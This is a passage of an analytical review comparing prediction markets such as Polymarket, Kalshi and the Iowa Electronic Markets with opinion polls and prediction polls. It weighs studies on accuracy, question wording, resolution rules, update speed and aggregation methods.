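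The *New York Times* compared prediction markets with election forecasts over a longer period of the campaign. These forecasts are statistical models that turn opinion polls and other indicators into probabilities. According to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), the newspaper found that the markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the race, but did better as Election Day approached and the polling became stale.

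Matching the accuracy of a free statistical forecast is a modest achievement for a market, because traders can read the forecast before they bet. For most of the autumn, trading on Polymarket and Kalshi seems to have added little information beyond the models. Near the end, traders had late news that was slow to show up in the models.

The analysis commercially benefits one company, FiftyPlusOne, which publishes election forecasts and sells access to its data to campaigns and financial firms. Morris (2026), who writes for the company, reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the newspaper's scores put the company's model first over the whole cycle. He concedes that the markets beat the model on individual races in the last few days before the election, but argues that the early autumn matters more because campaigns are then deciding where to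 spend. This is a reasonable view of what forecasts are for, but a trader or a newspaper reader on the eve of the election would care more about accuracy in the final days.

Morris also argues that FiftyPlusOne did even better than the newspaper's analysis shows, because it was far better calibrated on whether the Democrats would control the House. Calibration cannot be measured on a single event. FiftyPlusOne scored better because it gave a higher probability to the outcome that happened, but a forecaster who always favoured the Democrats would have scored better too.

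The newspaper's test was broader than Good Judgment's, since it followed the forecasts from 90 days out and included several forecasters with different methods. But it covers only one national election, in which a single shift in opinion affected hundreds of races. It also leaves out prediction polls, because FiftyPlusOne's model and its rivals use opinion polls instead. None of the tests here compared the markets, the models and a prediction poll on the same races over the same three months.

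### Who makes a large market accurate?

The Good Judgment Project left open whether real money and thousands of traders would improve a market, and Polymarket has provided data on this. Theis Ingerslev Jensen and his co-authors examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in a Yale study, summarised in Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026). They conclude that about 3 percent of traders produce the accuracy credited to the crowd, and that the majority pays for it.

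Three percent of 1.72 million is about 52,000 accounts. The finding fits the theory of marginal traders, and it makes a large market look more like an elite poll than a broad average. The Good Judgment Project had to score people for a season to identify its top 2 percent, whereas skilled traders on Polymarket select themselves by betting more.

Traders can get good results by luck, so results alone don't prove skill. If all 1.72 million accounts made ten even-odds bets at random, about 1,700 would win all ten. Better evidence of skill is that the same accounts keep winning. One trader can also hold several accounts, so an account doesn't always represent a separate person.

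If so few people set the price, extra money from the others may not help much. Decker found no consistent tendency for bigger markets to be more accurate, but that comparison is weak evidence by itself, because people bet most on the events that interest them, and those may be easier or harder to forecast than others. He therefore used a natural experiment, looking for money that had arrived by chance. Polymarket's records let him link each account's bets across markets, and people who win a bet tend to bet much of their winnings in the kinds of market where they already trade.

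He gives the example of two traders who take opposite sides of an election that the market prices at 50 percent. One also bets on the weather in New York and the other on basketball. If the first wins, more money flows into weather contracts, and if the second wins, it flows into basketball. The election result is unrelated to either subject, so any change in accuracy should come from the money. He estimated the effect precisely and found it was zero. In the short run, extra money did not move prices, so it did not make them more accurate.

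Asterisk's essay argues that theory and practice both show that more bettors make a market more accurate. This is compatible with Decker's result, because his windfalls went to people who were already trading, and they put more money behind the same opinions. A new trader with private information could have a different effect, as could a professional firm that builds a forecasting model because the market has become large enough to repay the cost. Decker thinks the effect from firms is probable, but his experiment cannot measure it, since a firm would respond to the market's expected size long before any windfall recipient places a bet.

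## What was asked: question wording and answer format

The tests of Polymarket and Kalshi mostly compared forecasts of the same events. Much of the older evidence that markets beat polls comes from elections, where the questions differed. Traders bet on the result, while the polls were opinion polls, which asked voters about their own vote.

### A forecast against a snapshot

*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 national opinion polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. It used Iowa's vote-share market, where a contract pays $1 multiplied by the candidate's share of the vote, so a price of 53 cents is a forecast of 53 percent. Berg, Nelson and Rietz paired each poll with the market's closing price on the poll's last day of interviews, and rescaled both so the two main candidates' shares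 added up to 100 percent.

The market was closer to the result 74 percent of the time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, against 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the errors were 2.65 points for the market and 4.49 for the polls, and in the last five days they were 1.11 and 1.62. Averaging the five latest polls made little difference, so random sampling error was not the main reason the polls did worse.

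A pollster asks how people would vote if the election were held today. If a candidate has 60 percent in July and wins 54 percent in November, the poll may have been right about July. Berg and colleagues point out this difference but deliberately left the polls uncorrected, partly because most organisations that might run a market have no long record of past polls from which to build a correction.

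Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted these results but thought the comparison unfair. They first converted each poll into a forecast, using the record of polls and results since 1952. For each of the 200 days before an election, they estimated

forecast vote = 50 + α + β × (poll share − 50)

where the shares are those of the party holding the presidency, and α and β come only from earlier elections. Early in the campaign β is below 0.4, and by the end it is about 0.8. With α at zero and β at 0.4, a 60 percent poll share becomes a forecast of 54 percent. In practice α is usually positive, especially in summer, because polls at that stage understate the support that the president's party will receive.

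| Forecast | Mean error (points) | Days on which the market was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa vote-share price | 2.41 | |
| Latest poll, unconverted | 4.46 | 75% |
| Latest poll, converted | 2.13 | 45% |
| Week's average of converted polls | 1.7 | 37% |

The market's error is larger here than in the first study, at least partly because Erikson and Wlezien counted days instead of polls. Of the 964 polls Berg and colleagues used, 368 came from 2004, a year when the market did well.

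The conversion gave the polls a small lead over the market, but the comparison covered only five elections. Compared with the latest poll, the market was still more accurate in 1996 and 2000. Because correcting only the polls might have been unfair, Erikson and Wlezien also corrected the market prices in the same way. The polls were then more accurate on 62 percent of days.

### The same exchange, a different contract

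Iowa also ran a winner-take-all market, whose contracts pay $1 if the candidate wins the most votes nationally and nothing otherwise. Erikson and Wlezien turned their converted polls into probabilities of winning, based on how far such forecasts had missed before. Over 656 days in the four elections from 1992 to 2004, these probabilities were closer to the outcome than the market's prices 87 percent of the time, with a mean absolute error of 0.26 against the market's 0.41.

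The exchange beat the converted polls on 45 percent of days when the question was vote share, and on 13 percent when the question was who would win. Erikson and Wlezien think traders overestimated how much the race could still change. More than 90 days before an election, the price stayed near 50 cents even when the polls clearly favored one candidate.

Four elections are too few to show that the polls' greater confidence was justified. In 1996 the converted polls gave Bill Clinton an average chance of 92 percent and the market gave him 71 percent. He won, so the polls scored better, but they would have scored better even if his true chance had been 80 percent. If four favourites each have an 80 percent chance, all four will win about 41 percent of the time. Mean absolute error makes the problem worse because it rewards exaggerated forecasts.

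The economist Justin Wolfers also thought the sample was too small. In an exchange that Gelman (2008) posted on his blog, Wolfers wrote that he and Erikson had a friendly bet on whether the result would hold up across about 100 state markets. Two later studies favour Wolfers's side. Rothschild (2009) corrected both polls and prices for their known biases in the 2008 races, and found the market more accurate early in the campaign and in races that were not already certain. *Forecasting Elections* (Vaughan Williams and Reade, 2016) drew on polls from 394 American elections and found that prediction markets gave the most precise forecasts, even after correcting the polls for bias. However, state races in one year share a national swing, so the 2008 evidence is much weaker than its number of races suggests.

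As in the Good Judgment Project, the market did best when compared with unprocessed answers. But opinion poll answers need processing for a different reason, because they aren't forecasts.

### Asking voters who will win

A pollster can ask voters who they think will win, instead of asking whom they will vote for and converting the answers into a forecast. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared the two questions using the American National Election Studies, an academic survey. In ten election years between 1952 and 2008, usually about a month before the vote, interviewers asked people in the same interview whom they would vote for and which candidate would carry their state. The data cover 13,208 respondents and 345 state races.

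The candidate most respondents expected to win did so in 279 races (81 percent), while the candidate most intended to vote for won 239 (69 percent). When answers to the two questions favored different candidates, the expectation question was right just over three quarters of the time.

The samples averaged only 38 people per state, which made the intention question less accurate. If the winner will get 53 percent of a state's vote, a random sample of 38 voters will show the winner ahead only about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for a sample of 1,000. After the elections, interviewers asked people how they had voted, and the majority answer matched the state's winner in only 70 percent of races. That was hardly better than the result for stated intentions, so few of the intention question's errors can have come from people changing their minds.

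Expectations suffer less from small samples because each respondent also knows something about other people. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that voters answered as if they had each polled twenty friends. If those friends did not overlap, 38 respondents would provide roughly the information of 800. Knowing about others also helps explain why expectations gave accurate forecasts even from very skewed samples, since a conservative with liberal neighbours can report on those neighbours.

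Respondents' expectations were also steadier than their intentions. During the 2012 Republican primaries, Mitt Romney trailed five rivals in turn in polls of voting intentions, while polls of expectations consistently showed him as the likely winner.

Rothschild and Wolfers suggest that markets beat opinion polls partly because a bet answers the question of who will win. If so, a survey that asks people who will win should achieve much of a market's accuracy. Graefe (2014) tests this directly in *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections*. In 193 of 217 surveys between 1932 and 2012, most respondents named the eventual winner. The forecasting project PollyVote, which uses this work, compares the methods over the last 100 days of the seven elections from 1988 to 2012. According to its page *US 2024 -> Expectations*, vote expectations cut the error of vote-share forecasts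 by 51 percent compared with opinion polls and by 6 percent compared with prediction markets.

With a typical market error of around 2 points, a 6 percent difference is about a tenth of a point, and seven elections are too few to distinguish that from a tie. The more important result is that changing the question removed about half of the opinion polls' error, which was enough to make a survey about as accurate as a market.

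Expectation answers also need a formula before they can forecast vote shares. PollyVote's is

vote share = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

where E is the proportion of people who expect the party in power to win. If half of them do, the formula gives that party 49.4 percent of the vote, a narrow loss. It needs E to reach 54 percent before it predicts a win.

Like a prediction poll, a vote-expectation survey asks people what will happen. But it usually asks them to name a winner instead of giving a probability, and it doesn't score respondents or give better forecasters more weight. Graefe compared expectation surveys with markets on the same elections, so he did not test a prediction poll. Good Judgment's comparison with Polymarket on the 2026 Senate races matched the questions better, because superforecasters and traders were both forecasting winners.

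### Dividing the same range into different categories

Two forecasting systems can produce different probabilities for the same event because they divide the possible outcomes differently. Psychologists call this partition dependence. People who know little about a question tend to start by giving each of the N listed categories a probability of 1/N, and then adjust too little. An event therefore gets a higher probability when it is split into more categories.

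Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated well-known experiments on question wording with 603 Americans. Half of the participants estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, a wording that suggests two cases, hotter or not. The other half estimated the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both groups were judging the same event, but the median answer was 24 percent for the first wording and 15 percent for the second. For a job applicant's chance of an offer, the median was 70 percent when the wording suggested two cases and 50 percent when it suggested ten.

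The effects were mostly weaker than in the original experiments, and one item, about a share price, showed no clear difference. The wording also did not matter when participants chose between a certain payment and a larger one that depended on the event. About 21 percent chose the larger payment under one wording and 24 percent under the other. Experiments with actual markets, however, show that partition dependence can still affect people who bet.

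Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested the effect in four sets of data. In the first, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather outcomes, according to a summary in The Journalist's Resource. The researchers divided the range of each outcome into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for the other, so each group had three contracts.

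One question concerned the temperature in Münster, Germany. In the first group, the contract for 20 to 23.9°C traded at 35.4 percent and the one for 24°C or more at 49.6 percent, for a total of 85 percent. The second group had a single contract for 20°C or more, which traded at 70.7 percent. The market probability of the same event was about 14 points higher when it was split into two contracts.

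A simple calculation shows how strongly a tendency toward equal shares could affect prices. Two of the three contracts in the first group covered temperatures of 20°C or more, compared with one of three in the second, so traders who gave every contract an equal share would have reached 67 and 33 percent. Suppose each price is a blend of the equal share, with weight w, and the traders' belief, with weight 1 − w. The 14-point gap must then equal w times 33 points, which makes w about 0.43. The traders' underlying belief in a warm day would then be about 99 percent, higher than either group's prices implied.

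The average gap was 15 points for weather, 23 for sports and 27 for finance. By the same reasoning, w would be about 0.8 for the finance questions, so the prices would have reflected the list of contracts more than the traders' knowledge. Real prices need not follow this simple blend, and these traders had only 20 minutes over two rounds. But the other data suggest that the effect persists with more time and expertise.

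In the second experiment, 456 players traded for several weeks on the 2006 basketball playoffs and soccer World Cup. In an example from Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, one group could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 playoff games or 8 to 11, and another only on 4 to 11. The players also stated their own probabilities, which were a median of 20 points higher for the divided range in basketball and 15 points higher in soccer. The researchers then studied 153 markets in economic statistics run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, where prices were reasonable forecasts but leaned towards equal probabilities. In records of 6.3 million racehorse starts, bettors overrated long shots more in races with fewer horses.

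Partition dependence is one of the few wording effects that researchers have found in both market prices and stated probabilities. The basketball and soccer experiment measured both among the same players, but it does not show which system is affected more, because nobody aggregated the players' probabilities using a recency filter, performance weights or extremizing.

Market design can add to the effect. The LMSR opens every answer at the same price unless the organiser chooses otherwise, so an event covering two of three categories starts at $67 and one covering a single category starts at $33. Traders in a busy market will soon move the price, but with few traders or little money, the starting price may still influence later prices. Polls have no starting price. None of the comparisons between the LMSR and prediction polls varied the number of categories to measure this.

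### Numbers, intervals and yes or no

Some studies used different answer formats for the market and the poll. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* asked chemists in Britain to forecast university chemistry departments' scores in an official assessment. The survey asked for one number between 0 and 4, while the market offered eight intervals, from "2 or less" to "above 3.5".

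To compare them, a researcher has to turn eight prices into one number by choosing a value for each interval. This is a problem for the lowest interval, which covers half the scale. If its price is $5, counting it as a score of 1.0 instead of 1.9 lowers the forecast by 0.045 points. The market's traders were also exposed to partition dependence, a bias toward giving each listed option the same probability. An equal split would give each of the eight contracts 12.5 percent, even one that covers scores nobody expects. The survey avoided both problems, but it didn't show how uncertain each person was.

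The study of untested hypotheses in DARPA's social science programme is better matched, because the same people answered a survey and traded in a market, and both covered whether a test would support the hypothesis and how large the effect would be. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found that the survey and the market gave similar averages in each format, 0.54 and 0.58 for the yes-or-no question and 0.16 and 0.17 for the effect size. The participants showed little ability to predict the results, so this agreement doesn't show which format is better.

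Only questions with several answers can have near misses, and scoring that gave partial credit for them changed which method led among the Good Judgment Project's ordinary forecasters. Dana and colleagues avoided this problem by using only yes-or-no questions, but their result may not apply to questions with several answers.

### Do people overrate "yes"?

The Good Judgment Project's market overpriced dramatic events that had to happen by a deadline. Its traders may have leaned towards "yes" or overestimated the probability of unlikely events. The remedy depends on the cause, because reversing the question's wording would remove only a bias towards "yes".

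The direct evidence gives little support to a general lean towards "yes". Ding and Feldman asked all their participants for the chance that each event would happen and the chance that it would not, and the two averages added up to between 94 and 102 percent. A lean towards "yes" would push the total above 100, but the only clear departure was below it, for one wording of the share price question. Each person answered both versions, though, which may have prompted some to make the numbers add up.

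Market evidence also fits the second explanation better. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) analysed 952,141 trades on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed, mostly on American politics between 2008 and 2012. For every extra 10 cents in a contract's price, its chance of paying out was about 12 percentage points higher. This is the favourite–longshot bias, in which cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply and expensive ones more often. A simple lean towards "yes" would have made expensive contracts overpriced too.

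An organiser could separate the explanations by asking half of the participants whether a minister will still be in office on June 30 and the other half whether the minister will have left. None of the comparisons described so far reports doing this in both a market and a prediction poll, so it remains unknown whether either method is less affected by how a question is framed.

### Resolution rules

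Organisers can settle identically worded questions by different rules. The standard example is the 2000 presidential election, in which Al Gore won more votes nationally but George W. Bush became president. Iowa's winner-take-all contracts paid on the popular vote, so Erikson and Wlezien count Gore as the winner. Rothschild and Wolfers count Bush, because their question concerned who would take office. A forecast that gave Gore 60 percent scores 0.16 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale if Gore counts as the winner and 0.36 if Bush does.

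The rule for naming the winner decides which method did better that year. With Gore as the winner, the converted polls had a mean absolute error of 0.43 and the market 0.50. With Bush as the winner, the same forecasts would have errors of 0.57 and 0.50. Over all four elections the polls would still have the lower error, about 0.30 against 0.41 for the market. The recalculation is a little unfair to the traders, who would have priced a contract on the presidency differently.

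Deadlines matter in the same way. Suppose a government has a 10 percent chance of falling in any month. The correct forecast is 47 percent for a question that closes after six months and 50 percent for one that closes two weeks later. A researcher who treats the two as the same question will mistake this 3-point difference for disagreement. The difference is nearly as large as the average gap between the two football markets of 2003, whose traders did disagree.

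A mismatch in question wording distorts the comparison most when the same event counts as "yes" on one platform and "no" on the other. For example, a leader could announce a resignation before the deadline but leave office after it, with only one platform counting the announcement. If both forecasts stood at 90 percent, one would score 0.02 on the 0-to-2 scale and the other 1.62. Over 100 questions, this one case would change the difference between the platforms' average scores by 0.016, almost exactly the gap that Dana and colleagues found between the market's prices and the traders' combined beliefs.

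Contracts on the same event can resolve differently if their wording differs. This risk is small for central bank decisions and Senate races, whose outcomes are rarely in doubt for long, and much larger for wars, resignations and ceasefires. The Good Judgment Project avoided the problem by giving its markets and polls the same questions with the same resolutions. Anyone comparing public platforms has to match contracts written by different companies, which requires reading both sets of rules before scoring either.

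## How participants update, and when each method is ahead

Prediction markets and prediction polls reflect news at different speeds, even on the same question with the same resolution rules. In a poll, each answer stands until the person who gave it revises it, so the combined forecast includes opinions from before the latest news. A market price can move as soon as one trader acts. How far it moves depends on how much that trader can spend and how much others will still trade at the old price.

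### One piece of news, ten people who react

Suppose 100 people think there is a 20 percent chance that a finance minister will resign by the end of the year. Prosecutors then charge the minister, and the right forecast becomes 80 percent. On the first day, ten people see the news and act on it. The table shows what each system would report that evening.

| System | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Poll, simple average | 26% |
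| Poll, latest 20 answers | 50% |
| Same, with the ten revisers weighted three times as heavily | 65% |
| Same, extremized with a = 1.5 | 72% |
| Market maker, ten traders with $1,000 each to spare | 46% |
| Market maker, ten traders with $3,500 each to spare | 80% |

The simple average barely moves because 90 of the 100 answers are out of date. Extremizing it would make the forecast worse, lowering it from 26 percent to 17, because the average is still below 50 percent when it should be above. The recency filter therefore has to come first. The filter keeps the latest 20 answers regardless of their age, so it catches up fully only when 20 people have revised. If nobody revises, those answers may be a month old.

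The market figures use the Good Judgment Project's settings, with the constant b at 250 and $10,000 in play money per trader. Raising the price of a yes/no contract from p to r costs $25,000 × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − r)), with both prices written as fractions of $100. Going from $20 to $80 costs about $34,700. A trader who spent the full $10,000 would raise the price from $20 to only about $46, so reaching $80 would take four such traders.

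The market is therefore more accurate than the poll that evening only if the people who saw the news have money available to trade. If most of their money is in other contracts, the filtered poll is slightly more accurate. In a double auction, the price could stop moving sooner because the first trader can buy only what others offered before the news.

### How often poll forecasters revise

How stale a poll becomes depends on how often its members update their forecasts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who forecast alone in *Small steps to accuracy*. Across four seasons and 481 questions, the average member answered 113 questions and revised only 43 of those answers. Members averaged two forecasts per question, the original and one update, although the median question stayed open for 81 days. The study included only people who had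 revised on at least ten questions, so the rest of the crowd probably revised less.

The researchers measured how often and by how much each person changed their forecasts on a random half of that person's questions, then checked accuracy on the other half. People who revised often and in small steps had an average Brier score of 0.292 on the 0-to-2 scale, while those who revised rarely and in large steps scored 0.432. Those are the scores a person would get by always giving the correct answer a probability of 62 percent and 54 percent, respectively. People who revised often but in large steps, or rarely but in small steps, scored in between.

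People who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no better than anyone else but ended with much better forecasts. Frequent revision therefore matters most for how a poll compares with a market late in a question.

Some revisions are necessary even when nothing happens. The government in the earlier example has a 10 percent chance of falling in any month, and so a 47 percent chance of falling within six. If it survives, the right forecast drops each month, to 41, 34, 27, 19 and finally 10 percent with a month to go. A forecaster who checks in monthly makes five changes of 6 to 9 points. One who returns only for the last month has a forecast that is too high until then, and makes a single change of 37 points. Many of the Project's questions had deadlines of this kind, which may partly explain why small,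 frequent revisions were associated with accuracy.

Small revisions seem to be a sign of skill, but copying them would not improve accuracy. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions up to 30 percent smaller, final scores became up to 4 percent worse. Revisions 20 to 30 percent larger improved scores by about 0.3 percent, so people were reacting slightly too little. A second test, based on how much a forecast should move given its initial uncertainty, showed that forecasts moved too much on average. Both results can be true if people change their minds back and forth too much but still end up short of where the evidence points.

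The researchers caution that their results may not apply in settings where a single event can sharply change the forecast, such as sport or drug trials. In the finance minister example, the right revision was 60 points at once.

About a fifth of all forecasts repeated the person's previous number, and people who did this more often were slightly less accurate. If the recency filter counts a repeated forecast as new, someone who re-enters 20 percent without having heard about the charges would push an updated forecast out of the latest 20.

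Before any question resolves, an organiser can see who revises their answers often. How often a person revised on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.98 with how often they revised on the other half, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. The fourth-season formula in *Crowd prediction systems* gave frequent revisers extra weight.

### Money tied up in distant questions

Tying up money until a question resolves discourages trading, and Page and Clemen (2013) show in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* that it also pushes prices towards 50 percent. In their model, traders want D dollars back on average for every dollar they tie up, and D is larger when resolution is further away. If p is the price as a fraction of $100, a trader buys only if she thinks the event's probability is above p × D, and bets against the event only if she thinks its probability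 is below 1 − (1 − p) × D.

Suppose D is 1.1 and the price is $80. The trader buys only if she thinks the event is more than 88 percent likely, and bets against it only if she thinks it is less than 78 percent likely. Buying takes a larger disagreement with the price, 8 points rather than 2, because it costs $80 and betting against the event costs $20. Under fairly general assumptions about how beliefs are spread, more buyers than sellers therefore stay out, and the price falls. At $20 the thresholds are 22 and 12 percent, so more sellers stay out and the price rises.

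Page and Clemen tested this on 512,612 trades in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. Events priced at 20 percent happened 15.3 percent of the time, and events priced at 80 percent happened 87.4 percent of the time. For political events, the figures were 10.9 and 92.8 percent. The distortion was larger when more than 100 days remained, as the model predicts. The model also implies that with D at 1.1 nobody would pay more than about $91, but traders on distant contracts did, so lost returns can't be the whole explanation. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

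Because the direction of the distortion is known, an organiser can partly undo it with a formula. Extremizing with a = 1.32, the constant the Good Judgment Project used for its elite polls, would turn 20 percent into 14 and 80 percent into 86, close to what happened on Intrade. The formula would not recover the knowledge of people who decided a distant contract wasn't worth their money.

### Paying interest on positions

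Another remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and in early 2026 their rates were 3.25 and 4 percent a year. Intrade had earlier paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000, but its prices on distant events were still distorted. One reason, according to Page and Clemen, is that skilled traders can earn more by using the money for other trades. Someone who earns 2 percent per trade makes 10 percent in five trades, far more than a bank pays.

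By February 2026, too few long contracts had run under the new policies to measure their effect, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* used simulated traders. Each market had ten AI agents, each running on the language model GPT-5.2 with $10,000 to spend. The agents traded in a double auction on an event whose true probability was 5 or 95 percent. They could also put their money in a safe asset earning 4 percent a year or a risky one earning 10 percent on average. Each column below averages 100 simulated markets.

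| | Resolves in 4 days, no interest | Resolves in 2 years, no interest | Resolves in 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final price's distance from the true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final bid-ask spread | 1.3 points | 2.7 points | 2.3 points |

The long wait reduced accuracy by 0.72 points, and paying interest removed 83 percent of that loss. The study concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, since Intrade's prices were off by 5 to 7 points at 20 and 80 percent.

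The comparison favours the simulated market, though. Its events were close to 0 or 100 percent, where Intrade's prices were also well calibrated. Each agent had also seen 200 random draws from the true probability, enough to estimate it to within a point or two without trading, so losing most of the money in such a market does little harm. The loss could matter much more if each trader held a different piece of the answer, as in the Caltech coin experiment. The drop from 75 to 17 percent of wealth is therefore the more worrying result. Interest helped most with that drop and narrowed the spread only slightly.

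Paying interest would probably have made little difference to the Good Judgment Project's traders, who could earn far more than bank interest by moving to a contract that resolved sooner.

### Prices just after news

When a question is close to resolving, traders' money is tied up only briefly, and accuracy depends on how well they react to news. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* examined Intrade's political contracts around 1 p.m., when the polling company Gallup released its opinion polls. Trading rose, and the first traders to respond were relatively inexperienced. In the hour after a release, an extra 10 cents in price went with nearly 14 more points in the chance of a payout, compared with about 12 over the whole period. Prices were therefore even further from accurate, since an extra 10 cents should go with 10 more points. In the following hour, more experienced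 traders arrived and partly corrected the error.

The releases may explain only part of the distortion. Prices were already less accurate than usual in the two hours before 1 p.m., when there was no new poll to react to. After the researchers controlled for the hour, the date and the time to expiry, the extra distortion was about a third as large, though still significant.

Basketball allows a more precise test because each score changes the odds at a known minute. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) matched Kalshi's prices with the play-by-play record of 1,438 NBA games. It estimated each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price, the score and the time left, using a model fitted to other games. Prices moved in the right direction immediately, but not far enough. When the estimated chance rose by 10 percentage points within a minute,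 the price rose by about 6.4.

The model was only as accurate as the live price, with a Brier score of 0.164 for both. Any errors in the model would make the market look more sluggish than it was. Better evidence of sluggishness is that prices kept moving in the same direction, by another 2 points over five minutes for every 10 points of initial shortfall. The shortfall was larger in markets with wide spreads and little trading. Traders could not easily profit from this drift because it was smaller than the bid-ask spread. Angelini and De Angelis also cite an earlier study of soccer betting that found prices adjusted quickly and fully to goals.

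The delays in these studies last minutes or a couple of hours, while a typical poll forecaster in the Good Judgment Project returned to a question after weeks, if at all. An hour's delay would hardly have affected the Project's once-a-day market price. But its markets were much thinner than Kalshi's basketball contracts, and their prices may have taken days to adjust as much as Kalshi's do in minutes.

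### Why polls should lead early and markets late

Polls are at their best and markets at their worst when a question opens. Every answer in the poll is new, and forecasting takes only thought. In the market, few people have traded, and those who could correct the price would have to wait months for their money. As resolution approaches, more of the poll's answers are old, while important news tends to come more often. A trader who corrects the price at that point gets paid within days.

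Most of the timing results fit a pattern in which markets trail early and gain ground later. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that polls led early, and the beliefs that Dana and colleagues collected from traders also had an early lead. In the 2026 midterms, the markets passed the statistical forecasts only near the end, and Polymarket nearly caught up with the superforecasters in Kansas during the last week.

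Given these mechanisms, the Good Judgment Project's team polls should have fallen behind the double auction in the final weeks, but they matched it. The recency filter probably explains much of this, and teammates who shared news would have prompted one another to revise. The elite forecasters, who revised often, slightly outperformed the market price without any filter, though their skill must also have helped.

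Opinion polls are an exception, because in Rothschild's 2008 data the market beat them early in the campaign, when a market should be weakest according to the theory. But in the summer many voters have not yet thought about how they will vote, and a prediction poll on the same day would have asked people to allow for that.

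## Why the studies cannot name a winner

The studies that set a market against people's stated forecasts reached different results, even when both sides forecast the same events.

| Study | Forecasters | Stakes | Market | How the poll combined answers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (2004) | Football traders and contest players | Real money, play money, contest prizes | Two online exchanges | Simple average, skipped games counted as 50% | 208 | Markets ahead |
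| Chen and colleagues (2005) | Same contest and exchanges | Same | Same | Simple average, logarithmic pool | 210 | No significant difference |
| Goel and colleagues | Football bettors and contest players | Real money, contest prizes | Las Vegas and TradeSports | Simple average | 2,017 | Market's error 1% smaller |
| Healy and colleagues | Students in groups of three | Small cash payments | Double auction and two other designs | Simple average after five rounds | 32 rounds per method and setting | Tie on simple task; poll beat double auction on complex one |
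| Graefe and Armstrong | Students in small groups | Play money, prizes | Market maker | Median after two rounds (Delphi) | 10 | No significant difference |
| Ungar and colleagues | Good Judgment volunteers, season 1 | Play money | Not stated | Simple average, then an early formula | 85 in the season | Market beat the average; formula beat the market |
| *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* | Volunteers, seasons 2 and 3 | Play money | Double auction | Simple average, then tuned aggregate | 261 | Market beat the average; tuned team polls beat the market |
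| Dana and colleagues | 535 traders, season 3 | Play money | Double auction | Tuned aggregate of the traders' own beliefs | 113 | No significant difference |
| Atanasov and colleagues | Ordinary and elite crowds, season 4 | Play money | Market maker | Tuned aggregate | 136 | No significant difference |
| Gordon and colleagues | Scientists | Money from the researchers; unpaid survey | Market maker | Simple average | 103 | Market ahead on absolute error, level on correct calls |
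| Good Judgment against Polymarket | Superforecasters and public traders | Real money | Order book | Company's own method | 25 rate decisions, 16 Senate races | Superforecasters slightly ahead, no significance test |

In the large crowds, markets did at least as well as a simple average of poll forecasts, except when the forecasters were elite. Tuned aggregates of poll forecasts did at least as well as markets on the main score of every study that used them. The method of combining poll forecasts therefore predicts the result better than whether people trade or answer polls.

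### Each side is a bundle

Each study compares particular traders, with particular stakes in one market design, against particular forecasters, who may work in teams. One formula combines the forecasters' answers. The study therefore can't test markets or polls in general. In the Good Judgment Project, several of these choices mattered more than the choice between a market and a poll.

| Change in design | Improvement in Brier score (0 to 2) |
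|---|---|
| Elite instead of ordinary forecasters, season 4 | 0.045 |
| Market maker instead of double auction, season 3 | 0.034 |
| Tuned aggregate instead of simple average, ordinary polls, season 4 | 0.025 |
| Tuned polls instead of markets, season 4 | 0.015 |
| Extremizing the elite market's prices, season 4 | 0.012 |

These figures come from two seasons and can't simply be added up, but they show how easily a researcher could produce either winner from an honest comparison of a prediction market with a prediction poll. Comparing tuned polls with a double auction would probably give polls a clear win, while comparing a market maker with a simple average of ordinary forecasters would give markets the win.

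The results also depend on what the comparison is meant to find out. A test of whether trading draws more information out of people than asking them does should keep the people, the teamwork and the stakes the same, as Dana and colleagues nearly did. A test meant to help an organisation choose a system should compare each one at its best, which for polls means using teams and a formula to combine forecasts. The Project's randomized trial came closer to the second test, though its double auction was not the best market available.

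Stakes are another factor bundled into the comparison. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, rejects the claim that markets need real money, but his evidence is the 2004 football experiment. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, lists a 2008 soccer study with the same result. It also lists a 2006 study that found real-money markets more accurate outside sport, where the Project's play-money markets operated.

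The claim that the Project beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent shows how a comparison can mislead when it changes several things at once. According to IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), also by Leech and Yagudin, the volunteers in the underlying study led by 35 percent when only they had the formula, and by a statistically insignificant 10 percent when both groups used markets.

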